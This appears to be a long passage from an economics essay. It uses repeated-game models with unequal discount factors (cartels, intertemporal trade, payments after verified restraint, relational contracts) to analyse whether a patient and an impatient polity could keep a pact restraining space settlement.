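In the cartels for beta carotene, vitamin B2 and biotin, the largest firms gave up market share to smaller ones to get them to join and keep them from defecting, according to research that Ortner cites. He suggests that the large firms may have been more patient because they could borrow more cheaply. But this history doesn't measure any firm's discount factor, and the smaller firms might instead have won their shares by bargaining hard.

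Flexible shares also give the parties something to disagree about. Andersson quotes a survey of cartels by Levenstein and Suslow, who found that bargaining problems ended about a quarter of cartel episodes and were much more likely than secret cheating to undermine collusion. The average-patience condition shows only that some workable division exists, and A and H could still fail to agree on one.

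### Partial restraint and the spread of patience

In *On the size and structure of group cooperation*, Haag and Lagunoff (2007) study a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players, in which each player chooses a level of cooperation between none and full and keeps to it in every period. They find that spreading the players' discount factors further apart, while keeping the average the same, never raises the highest average level of cooperation the group can sustain and usually lowers it. A and H, with δs of 0.95 and 0.4, can therefore sustain no more cooperation in this model than two parties that both have a δ of 0.675, and probably less.

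The working-paper version, Haag and Lagunoff's *On the Size and Structure of Group Cooperation* (2003), includes a two-player example whose formulas also fit the restraint game. Partial restraint could mean building launchers at a fraction of full speed, as long as the other side can see the fraction. The table keeps A's δ at 0.95 and shows the sustainable pair of restraint levels with the highest average. The last column shows what the two sides could achieve if they were free to divide the 6 in any way.

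| H's δ | Restraint by A | Restraint by H | With gains divided freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 80% | Full restraint by both |
| 0.2 | 100% | 40% | Full restraint by both |
| 0.1 | 37% | 11% | Full restraint by both |
| 0.05 | None | None | Full restraint, but only just |

With a δ of 0.4, H is a weak link in a milder sense, since it restrains only 80% of the way but A still restrains fully. A tolerates the 20% shortfall because it would lose more by punishing H. As H becomes less patient, it restrains less, until A has so little to gain from the agreement that it restrains less too. If H's δ is below about 0.066, they can't sustain any restraint this way.

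Letting H breach a little is one way to divide the gains. At 80% restraint, H gets 3.4 per period, exactly the minimum it needs. This leaves A with 2.4, whereas paying H 0.4 in return for full restraint would leave A with 2.6. The payment is better for A because each full breach by H takes 3 from A and gives H only 2.

This explains why the two models give different results for a spread in patience. In Obara and Zincenko's cartel, raising any firm's δ by 0.01 frees 1% of the market for the others. In Haag and Lagunoff's game, more patience helps only until a player is cooperating fully. Two parties with a δ of 0.675 would both restrain fully, but A and H average 90%, because A can't restrain more than 100% to make up for H. More generally, a player's cooperation rises more slowly as its patience increases, so a wider spread lowers the impatient players' cooperation more than it raises the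 patient players'.

Obara and Zincenko ask whether any cartel can survive, while Haag and Lagunoff ask how much cooperation a group can achieve with behaviour that never changes. Haag and Lagunoff acknowledge that agreements whose terms change over time might do better. Which model fits A and H depends on whether A can compensate H other than by tolerating some breaches. Tolerating breaches would defeat the purpose of a pause in space settlement, because a polity that sends a fifth as many probes is still settling space.

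The two models also differ on large groups. Identical firms need more patience to sustain a cartel as their number grows, because each firm's share shrinks while a cheating firm can still take the whole market. Haag and Lagunoff designed their payoffs so that group size alone does not affect cooperation among equally patient players. They find that doubling a mixed group can increase average cooperation. In a pair, a patient player's only partner is impatient, but if the group doubles to two of each, one of its three partners is patient. The patient players then cooperate more, and under certain conditions this outweighs the drop in cooperation by the impatient players.

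The right model for a pact among many polities depends on how much a single polity could take by breaking it. If it could claim everything the others were leaving alone, as might happen with resources in space, a cartel is the closer comparison, and each new member makes the pact harder to keep. The pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues partly support this. Four patient AI sellers kept prices 11% above the competitive level, and five kept them only 3% above it. However, three sellers kept prices 36% above that level, which was more than two sellers did.

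### A party that ignores the future altogether

No division of the gains can sustain an agreement with a party whose δ is zero. In the cartel, such a firm would need the entire market. In the restraint game, H would need 5 of the 6 units, leaving A with 1, which is no more than A would get from mutual breach.

Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, studied this limit by having one lasting player face a succession of opponents who each play once. H would be such a succession if each of its governments lasted one period and cared nothing about the next. A short-run player always chooses its best reply to what it expects the other side to do in that period. In a prisoner's dilemma where both sides move at once, it therefore always cheats, and so does the lasting player, however patient it is. A would get 1 in every period even with a δ of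 0.9999.

The result changes if the short-run player moves first in each round and the long-run player can respond before the round ends. Suppose each of H's governments chooses first and A copies its choice. A government gets 3 if it restrains and 1 if it breaches, so it restrains even if it doesn't care about the future. A could get 5 by breaching after H has restrained, but with a δ of 0.95 it won't. Fudenberg and colleagues note that the short-run player breaches again if it moves second. Liu (2024), in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, finds that moving in sequence also makes collusion easier to sustain among unequally patient firms.

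For polities, moving first means acting openly and early enough for the other side to respond before the breach brings its benefits and while the same government is still in office. An impatient government would be in roughly this position if it had to announce its launches a year ahead, but not if it could launch in secret.

An impatient party does no harm if it has nothing to gain by cheating. Fudenberg and colleagues mention models of manufacturers that maintain product quality to protect their reputations. A customer who buys only once can still rely on the manufacturer, because buying a good product is in the customer's immediate interest and only the manufacturer is tempted to cheat. A could make a similar promise to H, for instance to keep supplying at a fair price a technology that H wanted. Whether the promise held would then depend on A's discount factor and hardly at all on H's.

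## Can a difference in patience make agreement easier?

A difference in patience gives two parties more to gain from an agreement, because each can take its benefits when it values them most. It does much less to help them keep the agreement. Once the impatient party has taken its benefits, it has little reason to keep cooperating while the patient party takes its own over a much longer period. People in a laboratory experiment made such deals easily, but they were playing a game in which neither side could gain by breaking one.

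### Lending to an impatient partner

In intertemporal trade, the impatient party gains early and the patient party gains later, as with a loan. H, with a δ of 0.4, would repay up to 2.5 units next period to have 1 now. A, with a δ of 0.95, would lend 1 unit now for at least about 1.05 next period. Any repayment between those two figures leaves both better off. For a two-period loan, the range is about 1.11 to 6.25. Two parties with the same discount factor would have no such range and no reason to lend.

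Kochov and Song (2020), in *Repeated Games with Endogenous Discounting*, note that players with standard preferences gain nothing from trading across time in a symmetric game, but show that this can change if a player's patience depends on what happens in the game. Two governments that started out equally patient might then gain from such trades after a crisis made one of them less patient.

Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) showed in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* that players with different discount factors can get better long-run average payoffs than any mixture of the outcomes available in a single round. Players who share a discount factor can do no better than such a mixture, which in the restraint game gives A and H at most 6 between them.

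Suppose H breaches alone for two periods and A then breaches alone for ever. H gets 5 in each of the first two periods and 0 afterwards. Those two periods carry 84% of the weight for H, so its weighted average payoff is 4.2. A gets 0 in the first two periods and 5 in every later one. Because the first two carry less than 10% of the weight for A, its average is about 4.51. Both averages are well above the 3 that each would get from permanent restraint.

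### Why H would not repay

The plan collapses in period three. From then on the plan gives H 0 in every period, and H could get 1 by breaching. The two good periods that made up its 4.2 are over, so they no longer give it a reason to cooperate. A can foresee this, so it would breach from the start rather than give up 1 in each of the first two periods for a later gain that never arrives.

Lehrer and Pauzner found that many trades fail like this however patient the players are. Their result concerns the limit in which both discount factors approach 1 while the players' relative patience stays the same, which is what happens as the period gets shorter. Cutting the period from ten years to one raises H's δ to 0.91, but H still discounts the future about 18 times as fast as A. The loan still fails, because H would get a payoff of zero in every period after year 20.

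A trade can survive only if each party's average payoff from any date onwards is at least the minimum it can guarantee itself, which is 1 in the restraint game. Sugaya (2015), in *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs*, calls payoffs that meet this condition sequentially individually rational. Lehrer and Pauzner proved that, in their limit, these are the payoffs two players can sustain.

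Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019), in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, show how much the test rules out. In their lopsided prisoner's dilemma, one player can guarantee itself 4 and get at most 9, while the other can guarantee itself 2 and get at most 7. With suitable discount factors, some sequence of actions gives them averages of 8.9 and 6.9, almost the maximum for both, but no such agreement is sustainable. If the second player is much more patient than the first, a sustainable agreement can give the first nearly 9, but the second no more than 5.4. That is the most the second could average, with every period weighted equally, while leaving the first its guaranteed 4.

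The corresponding ceiling for A in the restraint game is 4.33, which it would get if it breached alone two-thirds of the time and both sides showed restraint the rest of the time. The loan to H was supposed to give A 4.51, more than any self-enforcing agreement can give it, whatever the length of a period.

### Trades that do hold

If A asks for less in return for letting H go first, the two can reach an agreement, provided both sides can respond quickly. Suppose noticing a breach and responding takes one year. H breaches alone for the first 20 years. After that, A breaches alone for three years in every four, and H for the remaining one. H averages 4.37 and A averages 3.39, so both still do better than under permanent restraint. H accepts three years of zero payoffs because its next turn is close. At the start of each four-year cycle, the rest of the relationship is worth 1.08 to H, slightly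 more than the 1 it would get by breaching. If A took four years in every five, H would refuse.

If a response takes ten years, H is much harder to lend to. It would not accept two of A's turns in a row even if it could breach alone forever afterwards, because that reward would be worth only 0.4² × 5, or 0.8, at the start of the wait. H therefore needs a turn at least every other period.

Lehrer and Pauzner's limit doesn't cover a party as impatient as this. Balanquit (2011) examines that case in *Equilibrium Restoration in a Class of Tolerant Strategies*, using a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone breach yields 4 rather than 5. He proves that a patient player can't secure permanent cooperation by tolerating breaches only at the beginning, because when the tolerance ends, the impatient player faces the same choice as at the start and makes it the same way. Tolerance works only if it recurs.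 In his example, the patient player always cooperates while the impatient one alternates between cheating and cooperating. This can hold when the impatient player's δ is as low as 0.26, although ordinary cooperation needs at least 1/3.

In the restraint game, the same arrangement works only if δ is at least 0.37 for H and 0.84 for A. The table compares it with other plans, assuming each period lasts ten years.

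| Plan | H's average | A's average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| H breaches alone for two periods, then A does for ever | 4.20 | 4.51 | H breaks it in period three |
| H breaches alone for two periods, then both restrain | 4.68 | 2.71 | H breaks it in period three |
| A always restrains, H breaches every other period, starting at once | 4.43 | 1.46 | Holds |
| The two breach in turn, A first | 1.43 | 2.56 | Holds |
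| The two breach in turn, H first | 3.57 | 2.44 | Holds |

The last two rows differ only in who goes first. When H goes first instead of A, A loses about 0.13 and H gains about 2.14, and the agreement holds either way. Unequal patience therefore has a limited benefit, because it settles who goes first, which two equally impatient parties might fight over.

None of the workable plans in the table would pause the settlement of space, and taking turns at settlement may not be possible. A country that claims an asteroid during its turn is unlikely to hand it back when the turn ends, and 20 years of unopposed launches by H might leave little for A to take. If a single breach can't be undone, A and H would both have to keep exercising restraint and trade something else. A might share medical or energy technology now in return for a larger share of distant resources later. H's later obligations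 would still have to be light enough that it prefers honouring them to breaching, so it matters when each side delivers its part.

Firms can trade market share, which is more convenient because it can move back and forth. Liu derives a path for a cartel in which the impatient firms start with the largest shares and gradually give them up to the patient ones. Gradually ceding a share is easier to sustain than losing it all, because a firm that still has customers has something to lose. But this arrangement can't sustain a cartel whose average patience is below Obara and Zincenko's threshold.

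### Groups of three or more

In a larger group, unequal patience can make punishment easier. With Kandori's staggered terms, the punishers' reward came only after the cheat had left, so the cheat could not share in it. When discount factors differ, delaying the reward can work even if the cheat stays.

Suppose H cheats, and the group needs help from an ally that gets the same payoffs as H in every period but has a δ of 0.95. A reward ten periods later keeps about 60% of its value for the ally and about 0.01% for H. Such a reward gives the ally a reason to help punish H while making the punishment hardly any milder for H.

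*A folk theorem for repeated games with unequal discounting* (Chen and Takahashi, 2012) extended Lehrer and Pauzner's result to any number of players. It requires that no two players have equivalent preferences over the repeated game as a whole, though their payoffs in each round may be identical. This condition lets the group tailor punishments to each player. Each party must still expect more than its guaranteed minimum at every point in the game, so a large group can't force H to accept an endless run of zeros either.

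Sugaya extended the theorem to cases where the players see only an imperfect public signal of what everyone has done. His version requires signals that help show which of two players is more likely to have cheated, and whether the others are carrying out a punishment. The group can then shift benefits from the probable cheat to the probable victim. For a pact among several polities, identifying who cheated may therefore matter as much as detecting that someone did. If an inspection system could detect an illicit launch but not tell whose it was, the parties would have to punish everyone or nobody.

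Unequal patience can also complicate bargaining. Salonen and Vartiainen (2008), in *Valuating payoff streams under unequal discount factors*, consider a patient and an impatient party who must decide which of them gets a single indivisible prize each period. If both had the same discount factor of at least 1/2, they could achieve any division of the total value by choosing who gets each prize. With unequal factors, the set of possible divisions has gaps, and the most one party can get may jump as the other's payoff changes. The patient party can easily find its best sequence that still gives the impatient party its minimum, but the equivalent calculation is very hard for the impatient party. A lottery for each prize would fill the gaps, so this is a problem mainly for parties that can't divide what they are trading and won't draw lots for it.

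### An experiment with patient and impatient players

All of this assumes that people can spot a trade across time and trust one another enough to make it. Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2024), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, tested this assumption with 204 participants at a Princeton laboratory. In each round, two players each chose one of two actions. Their choices could match in two ways. One paid 6 to the first player and 1 to the second, and the other paid the reverse. Otherwise, both got 0.

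The experimenters gave each player a separate chance of staying in the game after every round, which served as that player's discount factor. Both players kept playing in blocks of 12 rounds and learned only afterwards which rounds had counted, so that neither dropped out before the other. Each participant played ten games with randomly chosen partners and could chat freely with the partner before each one. Players earned $7.50 per 100 points.

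There were four combinations of continuation chances. The table shows how pairs played the first 12 rounds of their last five games. Taking turns meant alternating between the two matching outcomes, usually every round. In intertemporal trade, one player got the 6 for the first few rounds and the other got it from then on.

| Chances of continuing | Took turns | Intertemporal trade | Anything else |
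|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 53% | 19% | 28% |
| 90% and 90% | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| 40% and 30% | 39% | 22% | 39% |
| 90% and 30% | 1% | 93% | 6% |

A large gap in patience led almost everyone to trade, and the early concession was about the right size. Agranov and colleagues judged outcomes by the sum of the two players' weighted averages. By that standard, the impatient player should get the 6 for exactly two rounds, because round two carries 21% of the weight for the impatient player and 9% for the patient one, while round three carries 6.3% and 8.1%. About 30% of pairs agreed on two rounds and 69% on three. Even with three, both players did better than if they had alternated with the impatient player going first. The patient player averaged 4.65 instead of 3.37, and the impatient player 5.87 instead of 4.85.

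A small gap helped in another way. When both players had a 30% chance of continuing, each badly wanted the 6 in the first round, and 10% of conversations ended without an agreement. Raising one player's chance to 40% cut that share to less than 1%. The players now had an obvious rule for who should go first, and in 85% of the agreements to alternate every round, the more impatient player was to go first. Failures to match became significantly less common, although many pairs still followed no simple pattern. The choice between the last two rows of the restraint-game table would probably be just as easy.

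No player who agreed to an intertemporal trade in the 90% and 30% games broke the agreement. In the games between two impatient players, a few broke an agreement to take turns. This happened within the first two rounds in seven pairs at 30% and 30% and seven at 40% and 30%. In 11 of those 14 pairs, the partner responded in the next round by playing for its own 6.

This is encouraging about whether people can find a good trade, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they would honour one when they could gain by cheating. In the late phase of the experiment, the impatient player gets 1 by keeping to the agreement and 0 by departing from it. In the late phase of the loan between A and H, these numbers are reversed. The patient player wasn't tempted to withhold the early concession either, since refusing would have left both players with nothing in that round.

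No published experiment seems to have paired a patient person with an impatient one in a prisoner's dilemma. Kim (2023), in *The Effects of Time Preferences on Cooperation*, came close. Participants made all their decisions in one sitting but received the payoffs from successive rounds either weekly or monthly. Those paid weekly, who had less time to wait, cooperated more. This supports the basic link between patience and cooperation, but the experiment compared payment schedules rather than pairing patient players with impatient ones. Keppo and colleagues did pair patient and impatient AI sellers, but in a pricing game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Agranov and colleagues suggest testing a wider variety of games. A dilemma in which the patient player had to concede first would be the most informative for A and H.

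### Trade after superintelligence

With a binding contract, A and H could get the full 4.2 and 4.51 that they can't sustain on their own. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, raises the possibility that such contracts will exist. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect some reasons for trade to fade as technology advances, but differences in time preference to remain. For example, investors with superintelligent advisers might rarely disagree about what an asset is worth. But some groups might still want goods soon, perhaps to benefit people already alive, while others might not mind when they get theirs.

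Moorhouse and MacAskill think large gains from trade are especially unlikely between groups that don't discount the future and always want more resources. Two polities like A might both want every galaxy they could reach and have little to offer each other. On this view, H would be an easier partner because its impatience makes it barely value distant galaxies, so it might give up a claim to them in return for a better life for its citizens this decade.

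Their optimism about completing such trades depends heavily on enforcement. They suggest that superintelligence could enable "iron-clad contracts", which would remove the need for mutual trust, but they also worry that threats could undo much of the benefit. A contract that neither side could break would work like an outside enforcer. It could enforce a permanent pause as easily as a loan, even if H later had little incentive to comply. But A and H might need their agreement before anyone had built a system to enforce it. Both would also have to trust that system, and a polity that feared a rival's superior AI might not want to depend on a system it couldn't inspect. Until such contracts exist, A and H can make only the more modest deals that H would keep voluntarily.

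### When nobody knows the exact discount factors

Designing a trade like the one with 20 years for H and then three years in four for A seems to require knowing how patient each side is, and governments would have at best a rough idea. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, study agreements that don't depend on this knowledge. In a Blackwell equilibrium, the same strategies are best for every discount factor above some level. They point out that this is an advantage for countries and political parties, whose members may differ in patience, because all the members will agree that sticking to the strategy is best as long as they are all patient enough.

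This doubt is milder than the one Maor and Solan examined, where a player might not know whether the other was patient enough to cooperate at all. Here both sides know that they are patient enough, but not by how much. They lose little from this uncertainty if each can see exactly what the other does. The trigger strategy in the restraint game works for any δ of at least 1/2. The four-year cycle works for any yearly δ above about 0.87 for H, provided A is willing to wait out the first 20 years.

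Even so, H might keep an agreement that it should not have signed. Suppose H's yearly δ turned out to be 0.99 instead of 0.91. H would still keep to the cycle, but its average would be about 1.9, well below the 3 it could have had from permanent restraint. A government that underestimated its successors' patience could therefore commit them to a poor agreement, even if both sides kept to it.

Not knowing the discount factors does more harm when monitoring is imperfect. Cavounidis and colleagues give an example in which two players see only a shared signal, such as a market price, that is usually high when both cooperate. Occasionally cheating at random raises the best equal payoff from 1 to about 1.04, because mutual cheating makes the signal far more revealing. But a player will choose at random only if it is indifferent between cooperating and cheating, and to keep it indifferent, later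 rewards must be set to match its exact discount factor. If the discount factors are unknown, the players lose the extra 0.04.

The loss is far greater when each side has only private evidence of what the other has done and the two sides' errors are unrelated. In a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, permanent breach is then the only Blackwell equilibrium. These results apply to parties that are already patient, so they don't apply to H if a response takes ten years, though they could if it took one. Two patient polities that are unsure how patient the other is would do better to watch launches through a shared satellite network than to rely on separate spies.

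## Can early concessions keep an impatient state restrained?

An early concession can't by itself keep an impatient state restrained, because the state already has the benefit when it decides whether to comply. The state needs to have something to lose soon if it breaks the agreement. A patient partner can provide this by making a small payment after each period of restraint, for as long as the agreement lasts. A single early payment can work if it is made in exchange for a step that is hard to reverse, such as dismantling a launch site.

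H's impatience makes it willing to trade continuing payments for a much smaller sum up front. Suppose A commits to paying H 0.4 units at the end of every period forever. With a δ of 0.95, A values those payments at 0.4/(1 − 0.95), or 8 units today. H, with a δ of 0.4, values them at only 0.4/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.67 units. H would therefore accept 1 unit now in place of the whole stream, and A would save 7 units by agreeing. But once H had been paid, it would have no reason to keep its side of the bargain.

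### A lump sum, advance payment and payment in arrears

Suppose A can pay H, and each payment of 1 lowers A's payoff in the restraint game by 1 and raises H's by 1. If either side breaks the agreement, payments stop and both breach from then on.

If A pays H 8 units at the start and nothing afterwards, H still gets an average of 3 by keeping the agreement and 3.4 by breaking it. H has the 8 units either way, so the payment doesn't affect its choice, and a payment of 80 wouldn't either. A can foresee this, so it won't pay.

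A payment of x at the start of every period gives H something to lose. H already has the current payment when it chooses, so only the later ones affect its decision. It complies when

(1−δ)·3 + δ·(3 + x) ≥ 5 − 4δ,

which simplifies to x ≥ 2/δ − 4. For H, the minimum is 1.0. The payment has to be this large because H decides one period before the next payment arrives, and so counts it at only 40% of its value.

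Payment in arrears means that A pays in each period only after observing restraint in that period. Some donors pay governments for keeping forests standing in roughly this way. A breach now costs H the current payment as well as the later ones, so H complies when

3 + x ≥ 5 − 4δ,

or x ≥ 2 − 4δ. For H, the minimum is 0.4. The averages in the table leave out any money that H has already received when it chooses.

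| Payment by A | H's average if it complies | H's average if it breaches | Present cost to A if H complies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0 | H breaches |
| 8 at the start, nothing later | 3.0 | 3.4 | 8 | H breaches |
| 1.0 at the start of every period | 3.4 | 3.4 | 20 | Holds |
| 0.4 at the end of every period | 3.4 | 3.4 | 8 | Holds |

The lump sum and the payments in arrears have the same present cost to A, but only the payments in arrears buy any restraint.

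The figure of 0.4 assumes that the money arrives soon enough for H to count it as part of the same period. If it came half a period late, A would have to pay 0.63, and if it came a full period late, 1.0. With ten-year periods, a five-year dispute over inspection results would therefore raise the payment by more than half. Saving up the payments costs A even more. A would have to pay 1.4 if it paid once every two periods, 3.9 if once every three, and about 26 if once every five, although five separate payments of 0.4 total only 2.

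### Why H can believe A's promise

Payment in arrears requires H to trust A, because A gets H's restraint first and could then keep the money. A's patience makes its promise to pay credible. If A withheld a payment of 0.4, it would lose 1.6 in every later period, a loss worth about 30 units today. Breaching in the same period as well would raise A's immediate gain from 0.4 to only 2.4. In general, A keeps the agreement as long as its payoff after paying x per period, 3 − x, is at least 1.2, its average payoff from breaching. It will therefore pay up to 1.8 per period.

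Any payment between 0.4 and 1.8 therefore works, and the two sides bargain over the exact amount. A doesn't need to be extraordinarily patient, since it would keep paying 0.4 with a δ as low as 0.6.

A model by the economist Levin, summarised in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), helps explain why the patient side makes the better debtor. No court enforces bonuses in the model, so the parties can't credibly promise more than their future relationship will support. The gap between the largest and smallest bonus can be at most δ/(1−δ) times the surplus that the relationship creates each period, where δ is the discount factor. That multiplier is 19 with A's discount factor and 2/3 with H's. Levin assumed that both parties have the same discount factor, so his formula doesn't apply exactly to A and H.

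*Relational Incentive Contracts with Hidden Action and Unequal Discounting* (Chou, Itoh and Chen, 2018) drops that assumption. In its model, a principal (the party offering the contract) can't see how hard an agent works, so it promises a bonus for good results. The promise is credible if the principal is patient enough. If the principal is also more patient than the agent, the best contract pays the same bonus every period, even though the principal is free to vary the terms. An impatient principal may be unable to credibly promise a large enough bonus. It then has to leave the agent some of the gains, so that the agent will voluntarily pay penalties for bad results.

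Payment in arrears also works with less patient partners. With it, A could keep a party restrained whose δ is as low as 0.05. Payment at the start of each period fails when δ is below about 0.34, which is not far below H's δ of 0.4.

H's trust could still be misplaced if A has an alternative that H doesn't know about. Halac's *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* studies a principal who privately knows what it could earn elsewhere. If that principal has the bargaining power, it wants to understate its alternative, promise generous payments and then renege. A would stop paying 0.4 if it expected mutual breach to yield more than about 2.5 per period, rather than 1. It might expect this if it were secretly close to a technology that made H's restraint unimportant. That possibility gives H good reason to insist on prompt payments and to avoid letting a large unpaid balance build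 up.

### What happens when the payments stop

A's strongest threat using payments is to end them permanently, but once A does so, H has no payments left to lose. The United States met this problem in 1963, when it suspended aid to Sri Lanka after the country nationalised the petrol distribution facilities of Texaco and two other American companies. The Sri Lankan government responded by nationalising nearly all the other petroleum marketing facilities, as Thomas and Worrall recount in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (1990).

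A can use a milder threat if it pays more than the minimum. At 0.9 per period, H gains 1.1 by breaching. If both sides then breach for just one period before payments and restraint resume, H loses 2.9 in that period. H values that loss at 1.16 when it makes its choice, which is enough to deter it. Because A gives up 0.9 each time it complies, it needs a longer penalty for its own breaches, but three periods are enough. The extra 0.5 per period lets the agreement survive a breach or a false alarm, but it more than doubles the present cost of A's payments, to 18.

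### Buying a capability

A lump sum can also work if it changes what H can do. Suppose H dismantles some launchers, which cuts its payoff from a lone breach from 5 to 4. The threshold for restraint is then 1/3, as in Conitzer and Oesterheld's version of the game, and H complies without further payment. Cutting the lone-breach payoff to about 4.3 or lower would be enough.

Unequal patience makes this deal attractive, even though it makes a lump sum paid for future restraint unworkable. If H would otherwise receive 0.4 per period in arrears, the payments it gives up are worth 0.67 to H, while making them would cost A 8 in present value. Any price between those two figures leaves both better off, as long as the dismantling itself costs little. H should dismantle first, and A should pay once it has verified the work. If A then refused to pay, H could abandon restraint, and A would lose 2 units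 in every later period, a present value of 38.

H might secretly rebuild what it had dismantled. If rebuilding took one period and did not reduce H's payoff, H would do it, because it could then breach for the full payoff of 5. But if rebuilding reduced H's payoff by at least 0.27 units at the outset, H would not rebuild. H's impatience helps deter rebuilding because the loss comes before the benefit of breaching.

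Some irreversible steps are harder to bargain for because whoever completes them has nothing left to withhold. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (Kuang, Liu and Wei, 2025) studies an employer who wants an expert to train a novice who may later compete with the expert. Nobody can undo the training, no court can enforce payment for it, and the employer and expert have the same discount factor. The expert teaches nothing if paid in full in advance, and the employer has no reason to pay once the training is complete.

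The solution is to provide the training in stages. In the first period, the expert provides as much as possible without any advance payment. After that, the employer checks each stage and immediately pays the expert for all the future income he will lose by providing it. Spreading this payment over several periods would increase the employer's debt and his temptation to default. If both sides are only moderately patient, the expert never passes on everything he knows, because at some point the employer can't credibly promise to pay for more. More patience speeds the process up but never makes it immediate.

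Kuang and colleagues compare this with General Motors' 1997 joint venture with the Chinese carmaker SAIC. GM passed on its technology gradually, while the local government provided cheap land, tax incentives and preferential purchasing. SAIC launched its own brand in 2006, but GM was still holding back some key technologies in 2012. The example fits the model, though GM might have moved slowly for other reasons.

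A could buy a series of irreversible steps from H in the same way, paying for each one as soon as inspectors confirmed it. The best time to buy might be just before a government leaves office. In a version of the model where experts retire, each expert has fully trained his successor by the time he retires, because a capable rival can no longer hurt him. By analogy, an outgoing government might accept a low price for giving up a capability if most of the loss would fall on its successors. But those successors might also be the most eager to rebuild it.

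### Why agreements often favour the tempted party later

By the calculations so far, it is better to make concessions to H promptly, but in a well-known body of theory it is better to make the tempted party wait. One of the main models is by Thomas and Worrall, who began from the fact that at least 1,535 foreign firms had to give up investments in developing countries between 1960 and 1976. In their model, a company invests in a country each period, and the government can either accept its agreed share of the output or seize everything. No court can stop a seizure, but the company never invests there again after one. The company and the government have the same discount factor.

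In the agreement that is best for the company, investment starts below the efficient level and rises over time. The government receives nothing until just before investment reaches its peak, and from then on the terms can stay the same. The company can delay payment at no extra cost because a government that discounts at the same rate will accept a larger payment later instead of a smaller one now. As the later payment approaches, the government has more to lose by seizing the output, so the company can safely invest more. The delay ends when investment becomes efficient or when the company expects no further profit. If the company postponed payment beyond that point, it would rather leave than pay.

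A good year also raises the government's share of future gains, because there is more output to seize. Thomas and Worrall find that what the government can expect from the agreement sometimes rises and otherwise stays the same.

Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, showed that the same drift occurs in a wide range of relationships. In his model, a principal and an agent have the same discount factor. The principal must honour the current period's terms but can leave before the next period, while the agent can take what the principal provides and then renege. Every efficient self-enforcing agreement eventually settles on the terms that are best for the agent.

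In one of Ray's examples, an employee at first works longer and longer hours for pay that barely compensates for the effort, and later receives all the gains from the relationship. The employer's bargaining power affects only how long the first phase lasts, and an employee with all the bargaining power skips it. Ray's result applies when the agent has a real temptation to renege. Two very patient parties might be able to keep an efficient agreement without the terms shifting toward the agent over time.

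If A followed this advice, it would pay H little at first and promise it most of the gains later. But H is impatient, so A would have to promise it more to make up for the delay. If A skips the first payment of 0.4, it has to raise the second from 0.4 to 1.4 to keep H willing to comply. Valued at the end of the first period, that promise costs A 1.33, compared with 0.78 for two payments of 0.4. If A also had a δ of 0.4, both schedules would cost it 0.56, so the delay would not raise its costs, as in Ray's model.

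Ray noticed this problem. He thought it reasonable to assume that a poor borrower or employee would be less patient than the other side. Unequal discounting would then favour rewarding the impatient party early, as in Lehrer and Pauzner's work, and this would work against his own result. He left open which effect would be stronger.

### When impatience pulls the other way

In *Impatience versus Incentives*, Opp and Zhu (2015) modelled an agent who is less patient than the principal. They found that efficient agreements typically oscillate between favouring the agent and favouring the principal, even without random events. If the principal always rewarded the agent early, the agent would soon have little left to lose. If the principal always delayed rewards, it would waste money on promises that the agent barely valued. Alternating lets the principal do some of each. In an earlier version,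 *Impatience vs. incentives* (2014), Zhu and Opp reported that the oscillation occurs when the pressure to reward early and the pressure to delay conflict strongly. If one pressure dominates, or if the agent is the more patient party, the agreement settles down.

Prompt payment in arrears can probably prevent the cycle of generous and lean periods that this might suggest. In Ray's model, which Opp and Zhu adapted, the agent receives the payment promised for the current period before the principal observes its behaviour, so only later payments can deter misbehaviour. The same is true when A pays H at the start of each period. If A can instead pay immediately after verifying restraint, the current payment also gives H an incentive, so A has less need to make H wait. Chou and colleagues' finding that a constant bonus is best for a patient principal supports this view.

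Restraint in the running example is also all or nothing, so a larger promise wouldn't increase it. Oscillation would matter more if A were supplying something that H could seize, such as reactors or advanced computer chips. How much A could safely supply would then depend on how much H still expected to gain from the relationship, and that expected gain would take time to build up.

Private information creates a conflict that prompt payment can't remove. *Implications of unequal discounting in dynamic contracting* (Krasikov, Lamba and Mettral, 2020) studies a contract between a patient supplier of capital and an impatient firm. The supplier can commit to a long contract, but the firm can leave at any time. Only the firm knows whether its productivity is high or low, and either level in one period makes the same level more likely in the next.

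A highly productive firm is tempted to report low productivity so that it can pay less. The supplier discourages this by giving firms that report low productivity too little capital. If both sides were equally patient, the supplier could make the firm pay in advance for the benefits it would later receive for telling the truth, and the shortage of capital would eventually disappear. But an impatient firm won't pay enough for those benefits. If the supplier promises it x next period, the firm will give up at most x times its own discount factor today, while the promise costs the supplier x times its own, higher discount factor. The supplier loses the difference, which would be 0.55 per unit promised with A and H's discount factors.

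The shortage of capital therefore never ends permanently. It shrinks while the firm keeps reporting low productivity, disappears when the firm reports high productivity, and returns with the next low report. Krasikov and colleagues prove that making the supplier extremely patient doesn't stop the shortage from recurring unless the firm becomes extremely patient too.

H's private information would probably be about how much it could gain by breaching. If a lone breach were worth 5.5 to H instead of 5, A would have to pay 0.7 in arrears instead of 0.4. H would therefore have an incentive to report 5.5 even if the true figure were 5, and A would have to choose between overpaying and risking a breach. Being more patient wouldn't help A work out which figure was true.

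### Larger payments early, but a floor later

A can vary the payments from period to period as long as H always has enough to lose. If A pays in arrears, H complies at every date only if H's weighted average of the payments from that date onwards is at least 0.4. One payment can fall below 0.4 if later payments make up for it, but because H is impatient, they must exceed 0.4 by more in total than the earlier payment fell short. A can't taper the payments to zero, because H's weighted average would eventually fall below 0.4.

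Payments of 5, 3 and 1, followed by 0.4 for ever, would keep H restrained. If the schedule ended after the first three payments, H would breach in the fourth period. The agreement would then unravel backwards, like one with a known final date, and fail from the start despite the generous early payments.

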